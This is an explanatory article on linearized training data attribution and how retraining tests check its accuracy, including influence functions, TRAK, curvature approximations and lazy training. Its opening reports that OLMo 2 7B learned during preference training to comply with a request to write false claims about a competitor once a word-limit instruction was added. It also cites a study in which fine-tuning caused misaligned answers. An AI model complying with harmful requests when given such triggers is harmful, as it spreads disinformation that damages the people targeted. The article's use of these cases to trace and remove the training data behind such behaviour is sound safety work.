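# When linearized data attribution can be trusted for safety decisions

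## What data attribution predicts and how retraining tests it

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, to choose data for fine-tuning and, more recently, to trace a language model's unwanted behaviour to specific training examples. Most methods that run on large language models replace the network with a linear approximation, because one can calculate how removing a training example would change a linear model without retraining it.

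Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a problem in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Late in its training, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. It learned this during direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and trains the model towards the accepted one. A formatting instruction triggered the compliance. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time. The checkpoint from just before preference training never complied with that version of the request. A developer would use data attribution to find which of the 378,000 preference pairs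 to remove. Ai2 describes this as a debugging problem of finding what changed and "which training examples caused it".

### Data weights and counterfactual retraining

The developer wants to know about the model that the same training would produce without the suspect pairs. Training that model and examining it is called counterfactual retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a data weight, a number that multiplies the example's loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example, 0 removes it, and a value in between counts it in part. The query is the output to be explained, expressed as a single number. Measured after training, the query is a function of the data weights, and each retraining run gives the value of that function at a single point.

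There is more than one way to reduce a behaviour to a single number. Goodfire was interested in the share of harmful answers, which they measured by sampling 100 answers to each of 120 prompts and grading them with a second language model. Gradient-based methods need a smoother measure, so their query is usually the loss, or the log-probability, of one particular answer. A low loss on a compliant answer means the model is likely to give that answer.

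The most direct way to score the examples is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example from the full dataset, retrains the model, records how its result on the query changed, and repeats this for every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the study of outliers in linear regression, where fitting the model once per data point already took so much computation that statisticians looked for shortcuts. For the OLMo data, the method requires 378,000 training runs, which would take about 43 years on one machine at one hour per run.

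Even with enough compute to retrain once without each example, the results would be noisy. Two runs on identical data give different networks because the initialization and the order of the data differ, and the effect of one example among hundreds of thousands is usually smaller than that difference. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that this randomness often overwhelms the leave-one-out signal, and its own accuracy figures dropped sharply in tests of single removals. Getting a usable leave-one-out value requires averaging over many runs for every example, which multiplies an already impractical amount of compute.

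### The influence function

By the 1970s, statisticians had a way to approximate the effect of removing an example when actually removing it took too much computation. They calculated the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight and extrapolated. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional", that is, the rate at which an estimate changes as a little weight shifts within the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to modern machine learning. The influence function is the slope of the query with respect to an example's weight, measured where all weights equal 1. Following that slope in a straight line until the example's weight reaches 0 gives the predicted effect of removing it.

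For a model that minimizes its average loss over n training examples, the predicted change in the query when example z goes is

$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $f$ for the query and $L$ for the training loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and removing $z$ from the training data lets the parameters move that way. The matrix $H$, the Hessian of the training loss, describes how strongly the rest of the data limits this movement. The parameters move far in directions where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it curves sharply. The gradient of the query, $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$, converts this movement into a change in the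 behaviour. If the query is the loss on a harmful answer, a positive score marks an example that made the answer more likely, since removing it raises that loss. Each example's gradient takes a single backward pass to compute, and the developer never has to retrain the model.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that there is one best set of parameters, and that training has found it. Logistic regression meets these conditions. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression model of handwritten digits on one image it had misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, retraining after each removal, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. With a convolutional network, they saved compute by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the removed example. Bae and colleagues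 repeat the objection that if the network had not converged, the result may reflect the extra training more than the missing example.

### The linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out values take too much compute and are too noisy to serve as ground truth, so researchers mostly remove many examples at once instead. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard measure of accuracy.

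1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Train the model on each subset, several times with different random seeds, and average the query over the seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples that are missing from it. The sum is the predicted change in the query. (Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples that remain, with the opposite sign, which gives the same order.)
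4. Rank the subsets by predicted change and by actual change, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.
5. Repeat for many queries and average.

The table gives an invented example with five subsets and one query, which is the loss on a harmful answer. The changes are relative to the model trained on all the data, and rank 1 is the smallest change.

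| Subset | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | +0.31 | 2 | 3 |
| B | +0.11 | +0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| C | +0.02 | +0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| D | +0.09 | +0.52 | 4 | 4 |
| E | +0.06 | +0.24 | 3 | 2 |

Only A and E have traded places, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Real values tend to be much lower. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, Park and colleagues' own method reached 0.355 using a hundred independently trained models.

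The predictions in the table are also four to six times too small, but this does not affect the LDS, which would still be 0.9 if they were all multiplied by ten. This matters in practice because influence functions seem to err in this way. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that, in high-dimensional models, they commonly underestimate the effect of removing a group but still put the groups in nearly the right order. The paper's explanation is that each example's score is too small by some factor, and the order is preserved when that factor is similar for most examples. A developer can still use such predictions to judge which of two removals has the larger effect, but not whether a removal will bring harmful answers below some limit.

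The random subsets create a second gap. Suppose that 3,000 of the 378,000 preference pairs cause the harmful compliance. Each random half of the data contains about 1,500 of them, give or take a few dozen, so the LDS measures how well a method predicts the small differences between such halves. The developer intends to remove all 3,000, and no random subset leaves out close to that many.

Training randomness also pulls the LDS towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) derives the size of this effect. If λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and each subset gets R training runs, the measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). The rank version behaves almost the same. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for the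 language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. With five runs per subset, a flawless method would score about 0.77 on the images and 0.96 on the text. A low LDS can therefore partly reflect measurement noise, and values from papers with different numbers of seeds are hard to compare. Testing on few subsets adds a further bias. The paper offers corrections for both biases, which reproduced the usual five-seed values with two to five times fewer training runs.

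The retraining test still requires many training runs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets throughout, with five runs per subset for GPT-2 and twenty for CIFAR-10, for totals of 500 and 2,000 runs. Some researchers reuse shared results instead. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) takes its 100 retrained GPT-2 results from a public release. Developers can't do this for their own model if nobody has already retrained it that many times.

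### The top-ranked removal test

In the other common test, researchers delete the highest-scoring training examples, retrain the model, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This is closer to what the developer plans to do. Goodfire ran this test on the OLMo preference data, deleting up to 30,000 pairs and repeating preference training from the checkpoint saved just before that stage.

Park and colleagues used retraining to test whether the texts that state a fact are the ones a model relies on to learn it. They trained a small language model, mT5, on a set of short texts and had a list of the texts that stated each fact. Text search was better than their attribution method at finding the listed texts. But when they deleted texts and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34% after deleting the texts their method chose, 12% after deleting the texts that stated the facts,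 and 10% after deleting the texts that text search chose. The model had evidently learned much of what it knew from texts that a reader would not have listed. Checking whether the top-ranked examples look plausible is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

A removal test needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The advice made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 documents that an influence-function method ranked highest lowered the rate to 12.2%, but deleting 6,000 at random lowered it to 13.9%, so most of the reduction came from having less data.

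The number of trainings needed depends on how many behaviours share a ranking. Bae and colleagues made a separate ranking for each of 100 test examples, removed six different amounts of data and trained three times for each, which comes to as many as 1,800 trainings per method. Researchers reduce this number when they test large models. *Daunce* (2025) adds up the scores over all the test questions to produce a single ranking, and ran the test this way on models of seven and eight billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. A single ranking doesn't test whether the method can distinguish one query from another.

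Even the full test checks only the top of the ranking, so a method could order the remaining 90% of the data at random and still pass. Experimenters also report how far the behaviour fell but seldom how far the scores had predicted it would fall, so the test usually doesn't check a forecast. A failed test could mean either that the ranking was wrong or that no small set of examples was responsible for the behaviour. Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation for several habits of chat models that they tried and failed to filter out.

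### From a score to a prediction

Both tests check only the final prediction, so they don't show which step caused an error, and neither can be run on a model too large to retrain. It therefore helps to write out the five premises of the argument that leads from an influence score to the claim "removing this data would change the model in this way".

1. **The network behaves like its tangent model near the relevant point.** The tangent model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around a fixed point, usually the end of training. It is linear in the parameters, with the network's gradients as its features, and the inner product of two examples' gradients (the tangent kernel) measures how similar they are. Removing data moves the parameters, and the premise is that over that distance the network's outputs change as the tangent model's do.

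2. **The curvature estimate is good enough.** For a model with seven billion parameters the matrix $H$ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody writes it down. Practical methods work with a stand-in. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual one, the Gauss-Newton matrix, with a small constant added along the diagonal to make sure that it has an inverse. The premise is that scores computed with the stand-in are close to those that the true curvature would give.

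3. **The score answers the retraining question being asked.** "What if we had trained without these pairs?" can mean starting from scratch, or repeating only the last stage, as Goodfire did. It can also refer to the average over many new runs or to this one model, with its own initialization and data order, a distinction that Ilyas and Engstrom insist on. The premise is that the developer and the formula have the same question in mind.

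4. **Single effects add up to group effects.** The forecast for removing 30,000 pairs is the sum of 30,000 scores, each computed as though the other 29,999 pairs stayed in. Park and colleagues point out that a first-order expansion in the data weights amounts to exactly this assumption. Deleting the top of a list relies on it too: *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this way of choosing a group leaves out all interactions between examples. And as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes, two models can respond differently to the removal of groups and still have identical scores for every single example.

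5. **What holds in small tested models holds in large untested ones.** The experiments of Vary and colleagues used an image classifier, BERT and GPT-2, models small enough to retrain hundreds of times. The model that a developer wants to repair may be thousands of times larger and have gone through several stages of training. The premise is that a method's accuracy carries over from the one to the other.

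## How a tangent-kernel linearization produces an influence score

Park and colleagues published the attribution method TRAK in the same paper as the LDS. TRAK replaces the trained network with a linear model, then applies a formula from 1981 that estimates how a logistic regression would change if one training example were missing. The other methods used on language models differ from TRAK mainly in the curvature matrix, though the linear model is harder to see in their formulas.

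### Gradients as features

A logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of an answer, which determines the answer's probability. To put a network into this form, Park and colleagues take its output to be the log-odds of the correct answer,

$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression. A language model predicts many tokens, so its output is the sum of the log-odds over the tokens.

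One difference remains: a network's log-odds depend on its parameters in a complicated way. The tangent model removes this difference by keeping only the first-order term around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$f(z,\theta)\;\approx\; f(z,\hat\theta)+g(z)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad g(z)=\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $g(z)$ has one entry per parameter and no longer changes, so we can use it as the feature vector for example $z$. Training the tangent model on the original data is then a logistic regression on these features, with a constant offset for each example.

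The tangent kernel, $g(z)^{\top}g(z')$, treats two examples as similar if training on one helps with the other, even if their texts have no words in common. If a developer takes one small step of gradient descent on example $z'$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds of the correct answer to $z$ in the tangent model rise by $\eta\,(1-p')\,g(z)^{\top}g(z')$, where $p'$ is the probability of the correct answer to $z'$. If the kernel is negative, the step lowers those log-odds.

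The features often cover only part of the network. When Park and colleagues used only the last layer, the LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120. For language models, the usual reason for leaving layers out is to save compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scored training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters, using only the gradients of the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers. Such a score misses any effect the removed data would have had through the other parameters.

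### Leaving out one example

When one example leaves the training set of a regression, the fitted parameters no longer minimize the loss. Newton's method treats the loss as a quadratic function and jumps to its minimum, so a single Newton step usually lands close to the new solution. For a logistic regression on gradient features, the step predicts that removing example $i$ lowers the query's log-odds by

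$$\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i},\qquad H=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,g_jg_j^{\top},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

The numerator is the influence function of this regression. It is the similarity between the query and example $i$, adjusted for the rest of the data by $H^{-1}$, times $1-p_i$, the probability that the model still gives to wrong answers on that example. The factor $1/n$ in the earlier formula is absent because $H$ is now a sum over examples instead of an average. In the denominator, $h_i$ is the leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the fit depends on example $i$. It appears because the Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data, whereas $H$ still includes the removed example.

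A model with a single feature makes the effect of leverage visible. It predicts a target $y$ as $\theta x$ and minimizes the squared loss with a ridge penalty of 1, that is, $\tfrac12\sum(\theta x-y)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2$. There are two training points: feature 1 with target 0, and feature 2 with target 1. The fitted parameter is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1\cdot 0+2\cdot 1}{1^2+2^2+1}=\frac13$$

Without the second point, the best parameter is 0, so removing the point changes $\theta$ by −1/3. The first-order score predicts a change of only −1/9, which is the gradient of the loss on the second point, $2\,(2/3-1)=-2/3$, divided by the total curvature, 6. This prediction is too small because 4 of those 6 units of curvature come from the second point and disappear when it is removed. Dividing the gradient by the remaining 2 units gives the correct change of −1/3. Dividing the first-order score by 1 −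 2/3 gives the same result, where 2/3 is the second point's leverage, its share of the total curvature.

| Removed point | Actual change in θ | First-order score | Leverage | Score divided by (1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, target 0 | +1/15 | +1/18 | 1/6 | +1/15 |
| Feature 2, target 1 | −1/3 | −1/9 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The second point has five times the effect of the first, but its first-order score is only twice as large. The corrected values are exact because the squared loss is quadratic. In a logistic regression, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so one Newton step gives only an approximation.

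A model fits high-leverage examples well because it was trained on them. In the example, the model predicts 2/3 for the second point and misses its target by 1/3. A model trained without that point would predict 0 and miss by 1. The first-order score uses the smaller error left after training, and dividing by 1 − leverage recovers the larger one.

*Newfluence*, a 2025 paper on logistic regression with about as many parameters as examples, also finds that classical influence functions underestimate the leave-one-out effect by the factor 1 − leverage, which differs between examples. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) examines how an example's own loss changes when that example is removed. As the leverage approaches 1, the first-order estimate captures a share of the true change that shrinks like (1 − leverage)², while the Newton estimate's share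 shrinks like 1 − leverage. Even the Newton step underestimates the change, because the loss on the example is not a linear function of the parameters.

This error matters to a developer looking for harmful data, because a few unusual examples that implant a behaviour are likely to have high leverage. *Rescaled Influence Functions* describes an experiment that added a mislabelled test image of a vehicle to the training data of a truck-or-automobile classifier. Influence functions clearly underestimated how much removing the image would change the classifier's prediction for it. The leverage-corrected scores were much closer to the actual change.

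### What TRAK drops and adds

The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. Park and colleagues shrink this matrix by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient from millions of entries to a few thousand. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed that such a projection approximately preserves inner products, and gradient descent in the tangent model depends on the features only through their inner products. Storing the random matrix for 300 million parameters and 1,024 projected dimensions would take more than a terabyte, so their program generates its entries as needed.

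With $\phi$ for a projected gradient and $\Phi$ for the matrix that has the training examples' projected gradients as its rows, TRAK's score from a single model is

$$\tau_i=\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Park and colleagues drop two parts of the Newton formula, the division by 1 − leverage and the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ inside the curvature matrix. Without those weights, every training example counts equally in the matrix. They also avoid computing the tangent model's offsets by taking each $p_i$ from the network itself.

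They justify these omissions by experiment. On CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the simplified score reached an LDS of 0.499. Restoring the leverage term left it at 0.499, and restoring the weights lowered it to 0.403. Removing the factor $1-p_i$ lowered it to 0.391, and removing the matrix $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$ lowered it to 0.056. The score evidently needs the matrix, but the version closest to the theory was not the most accurate, possibly because a well-trained classifier is nearly certain about most of its training data, so under the theoretical weights a few uncertain examples largely determine the curvature matrix.

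Projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions largely removes the leverage problem from the compressed model, but the network itself may still depend heavily on single examples. The leverages of all examples sum to at most the number of features. If a developer projected the gradients of the 378,000 OLMo preference pairs to 4,000 dimensions, the average leverage would be at most about 1%. An unpenalized linear regression on the full gradients has more features than examples. If no gradient is a linear combination of the others, it can fit every target exactly, and every example has a leverage of 1. The LDS is also a poor detector of missing leverage terms because it ignores the size of the predictions.

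Besides saving memory, projection can improve the LDS. When Park and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the LDS rose and then fell. They suspect that a moderate number acts like a ridge penalty.

The last main step is averaging, which reduces the effect of training randomness. Park and colleagues train several models, each on a random subset of the data, and combine their scores. They average the factors $1-p_i$ separately from the rest of the formula and then multiply the two averages. For tasks with more than two classes, they also set small scores to zero. Much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging. On CIFAR-2, a single model gave an LDS of 0.096, compared with about 0.5 for a hundred models. Averaging the kernels first and computing one score from the result gave only 0.120. Several checkpoints from each run can replace some of the separately trained models, but a developer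 who has trained a large language model only once usually can't do most of this averaging.

### Other choices of curvature matrix

The other methods use the same form, $\nabla f_q^{\top}C^{-1}\nabla L_i$, with a different matrix $C$. With any of them, the developer can calculate $\nabla f_q^{\top}C^{-1}$ once per query and then take its inner product with each training example's gradient. The table shows how the methods differ.

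| Method | Curvature matrix | Changes to the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | None (the identity matrix) | None, or projection to save memory |
| TRAK | Unweighted products of log-odds gradients | Projection of the whole gradient |
| TrackStar | Products of loss gradients, from training data and queries | Rescaling by optimizer statistics, projection, scaling to length 1 |
| LoGra | Fisher matrix, one block per weight matrix | Separate projection for each weight matrix |
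| K-FAC | Gauss-Newton matrix, one block per layer, built from two small factors | None in the original form |
| EK-FAC | As K-FAC, with corrected eigenvalues | None in the original form |

With the gradient dot product, the score is the plain tangent kernel times the example's error, and it doesn't adjust for the other training examples. If a thousand examples have gradients in the same direction, say because they use the same template, they all score highly on any query that uses the template, even though removing one of them would change almost nothing.

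*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar. The method first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, as estimated by the optimizer during training, and then projects the gradient to 65,536 dimensions. Its curvature matrix combines gradients from the training data and the queries, with most of the weight on the queries, to reduce the influence of about a thousand directions shared by all queries of a task. Finally, it scales every vector to length 1, which keeps examples with very large gradients from appearing at the top of every list. The resulting score is a cosine between −1 and 1, so it can be used to rank examples but not to predict how much the model's result on the query will change.

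The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and LoGra compresses its rows and columns separately, which takes far less computation than projecting the whole gradient as one long vector. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied LoGra to a four-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned by training 129.9 million added parameters. They compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 16 by 16 numbers, for a total of 126,976.

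K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) can work with the full gradients by making two assumptions. It assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, so each layer gets its own block of the curvature matrix. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output, and K-FAC also assumes that these two are independent. It can therefore store one small matrix for the activations and one for the output gradients, and reconstruct the block from them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation, the directions along which it measures curvature, but measures the actual size of the gradients along each of them. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse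 Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that EK-FAC still assumes that layers are uncorrelated.

It is unclear how much EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction helps on language models. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) compared approximations step by step on a classification task and found that better approximations consistently gave better scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from the same correction on GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC. However, it tested a different version of the method, in which the gradients were first compressed and scaled to length 1.

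### Why these methods share the tangent model

Grosse and colleagues do not use the Hessian of the training loss, and neither do most others who score large networks. The Hessian has two drawbacks away from a minimum: it can have negative eigenvalues, which make the formula hard to interpret, and it can have zero eigenvalues, which make it impossible to invert. To see what the usual stand-in, the Gauss-Newton matrix, assumes, apply the chain rule twice to the loss on one example, treating the loss as a function of the network's output $f$:

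$$\nabla^2 L \;=\; L''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}\;+\;L'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$$

The first term of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output, and the second comes from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term. In the tangent model $\nabla^2 f$ is zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly the Hessian of the tangent model's loss. Grosse and colleagues note that for language models that choose tokens with a softmax, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the same as the Fisher matrix that K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate.

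A better approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore brings the score closer to the tangent model's prediction, but doesn't correct for the network's departures from the tangent model. Agreement between TRAK and EK-FAC is also weaker evidence than it looks, since those departures could make both wrong. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of a model's representations. The next section covers the evidence on how often networks stay close enough to the tangent model.

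Developers still have some choice over what to linearize. Park and colleagues describe two extremes. One is to linearize nothing, which leaves the full Hessian and requires a single Newton step to account for all of the network's nonlinearity. The other is to linearize the loss itself, but a linear function has no curvature and no minimum. Linearizing the log-odds is a middle option that makes the network linear while leaving the loss as the same curved function of the log-odds.

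Some methods use a matrix that weights examples differently from the Gauss-Newton matrix. In TRAK's regression, the Gauss-Newton matrix weights each example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. TRAK weights each example by 1 instead, and a matrix built from loss gradients, like TrackStar's, weights it by $(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 0.99, these weights are about 0.01, 1 and 0.0001. Grosse and colleagues compute the loss gradients for their matrix on answers sampled from the model rather than on the actual training answers, because only sampled answers give the true Fisher matrix.

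### Damping

A network with more parameters than the training data can pin down has directions in which the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero. The damping, $\lambda$, is the small constant that researchers add to its diagonal for this reason. Its effect on the score is easiest to see along the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the curvature matrix, with curvatures $\mu_j$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j \frac{(v_j^{\top}\nabla f_q)\,(v_j^{\top}\nabla L_i)}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

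If one direction has curvature 100 and another has 0.01, the flat direction gets 10,000 times the weight of the steep one without damping, and about 100 times with damping $\lambda = 1$. Damping hardly changes the weights of directions with curvature much greater than $\lambda$, and gives nearly equal weight to all directions with curvature much less than $\lambda$. With very strong damping, the score is the gradient dot product multiplied by a constant, so raising $\lambda$ moves a method continuously from EK-FAC to using no curvature matrix.

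A ridge penalty changes the trained model, while damping changes only the score, even though the two look alike in the formula. In the one-feature example, adding damping of 6 to the curvature halves the second point's score from −1/9 to −1/18. Its apparent leverage falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the leverage correction now gives −1/12, but the true change is still −1/3. If the developer had instead trained with a ridge penalty of 7, the fitted parameter would be 1/6, the true change would be −1/6, and the corrected score would again be exact. A strong penalty during training also makes the correction less necessary. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, the corrected and uncorrected scores agreed once the penalty was large.

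Grosse and colleagues justify damping differently. A damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact derivative for a modified problem, in which an example's weight changes while a penalty keeps both the network's outputs and its parameters close to their current values. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reaches the same formula from a probability distribution concentrated around the trained parameters, where the strength of the concentration corresponds to $\lambda$. Both justifications make the score well defined for a network that has not converged, but neither describes retraining without the example.

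Researchers choose $\lambda$ by convention or by trial. Yu and colleagues set it to 10⁻¹² for EK-FAC and to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry in each block for LoGra. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls as $\lambda$ grows, and proposes a way to find a good value without retraining. When *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 on small image classifiers, the accuracy of the simpler scores changed somewhat, but the accuracy of its own method hardly changed.

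### Why confident predictions receive almost no score

The factor $1-p_i$ in TRAK comes from the relation between two gradients. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ with respect to the parameters gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=-(1-p)\,\nabla f=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is simply $-f$. The two gradients point in the same direction, and only their lengths differ. As $p$ approaches 1 the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to nothing. The log-odds gradient does not have to: Yu and colleagues prove that its length, measured at the network's final outputs, always lies between 1 and √2.

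Any method that uses cross-entropy gradients gives almost no score to a token to which the model assigns high probability, because the token's gradient is scaled by one minus that probability. A token with probability 0.999 gets a factor of 0.001, and a token with probability 0.1 gets 0.9, 900 times as much. A document's score sums or averages its tokens' scores, so a few words with low probability can outweigh the words that state the relevant fact. TRAK uses one average probability per document, so every token in a document gets the same factor.

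Yu and colleagues showed this with a model they had fine-tuned on invented rules. For one query, cross-entropy gradients ranked a document that taught the relevant rule 1,499th out of 1,500, and the highest-scoring tokens were names of objects irrelevant to the answer. Log-odds gradients ranked the same document 12th, and the tokens that stated the outcome scored highest.

Others have found the opposite. Dropping $1-p_i$ made TRAK less accurate on CIFAR-2, and Chang and colleagues got their best results with ordinary loss gradients. The results may differ because the LDS evaluates predicted changes, while Yu and colleagues mostly measured whether a method finds the right documents. Leverage may be another reason. If a model is confident about a token because thousands of other documents teach the same thing, removing one document changes little, and a score near zero is correct. If it is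 confident because it learned the token from this document alone, the leverage is close to 1, and dividing by 1 − leverage would restore the score. Without that division, cross-entropy gradients give a low score in both cases, and log-odds gradients remove the reduction in both.

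## When a network stays close to its tangent model

The tangent model is accurate only where the network's gradients hardly change. Researchers say training is in the "lazy" regime when the network stays so close to its tangent model that the tangent kernel hardly differs between the start and end of training.

### What makes training lazy

The theory began with very wide networks. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, credit Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) with proving that the tangent kernel of a wide network stays constant during training. Width has this effect because each unit's weights have to move less. If a network adds up the contributions of m units and divides by √m, moving every unit's weights by δ in a helpful direction changes the output by about m·δ/√m, or √m·δ. Each unit therefore has to move by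 only about 1/√m to change the output by 1, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. Such small moves barely change the gradients.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the cause is less the number of parameters than the scale of the output. They showed that almost any parametric model trains lazily if its output starts close to zero and one multiplies that output by a large enough factor. A model with a single parameter is enough to show this. Let its output be

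$$f(\theta)=\alpha\,(\theta^2-1)$$

and let training start at θ = 1, where the output is 0. The gradient is 2αθ, so the tangent kernel is 4α²θ². To reach a target y, training has to raise θ² from 1 to 1 + y/α, and the kernel grows by the same factor. With α = 1 and a target of 1, the kernel doubles. With α = 100, it grows by 1%.

The kernel also grows by only 1% if α stays at 1 and the target is 0.01, so training can be lazy simply because the model starts close to its goal. This is the usual argument for treating fine-tuning as lazy. A pretrained model can already do much of what the new task requires, so its parameters may not have to move far.

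### Lazy training and nearby retrained models

TRAK and EK-FAC linearize the network at its final parameters, so using them for attribution assumes that models retrained without some of the data would lie close to those parameters. Most of the theory is about a different claim, that training was lazy from its starting point, and discussions of attribution often merge the two.

In the one-parameter model, the second can hold without the first. Suppose that α = 1 and that 50 training examples share the same input and have labels that average 1. With squared loss, the model learns the average, so training ends at θ = √2, where the kernel is twice its initial value. Suppose also that the query is a different function of the parameter, θ³. Removing an example with the label 1.98 lowers the average to 0.98, and retraining without it ends at θ = √1.98.

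| Model | Query, all data | Query, one example removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.828 | 2.786 | −0.042 |
| Tangent model at the start of training | 2.500 | 2.470 | −0.030 |
| Tangent model at the end of training | 2.828 | 2.786 | −0.042 |

Training was far from lazy, and the tangent model at the start of training predicts only about 70% of the effect. The tangent model at the end of training predicts the effect to within 1%, because the retrained model is so close to the original trained model.

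Lazy training also doesn't guarantee that retrained models are nearby. Two lazy runs from different random initializations each stay near their own starting point, so they can end too far apart for an expansion around one endpoint to be accurate at the other. In a very wide network the score may still be right, because the tangent kernel is almost the same for every initialization, but this can't be assumed for a network of ordinary width.

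Fine-tuning avoids this difficulty if both runs start from the same checkpoint. When both are lazy, they stay in the same region, where the network is nearly linear. Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint is therefore the most favourable case for the tangent model. However, as the next section explains, a derivative taken through the whole training run can accurately predict the effect of removing training examples even when training is not lazy.

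### Kernel behaviour in fine-tuning

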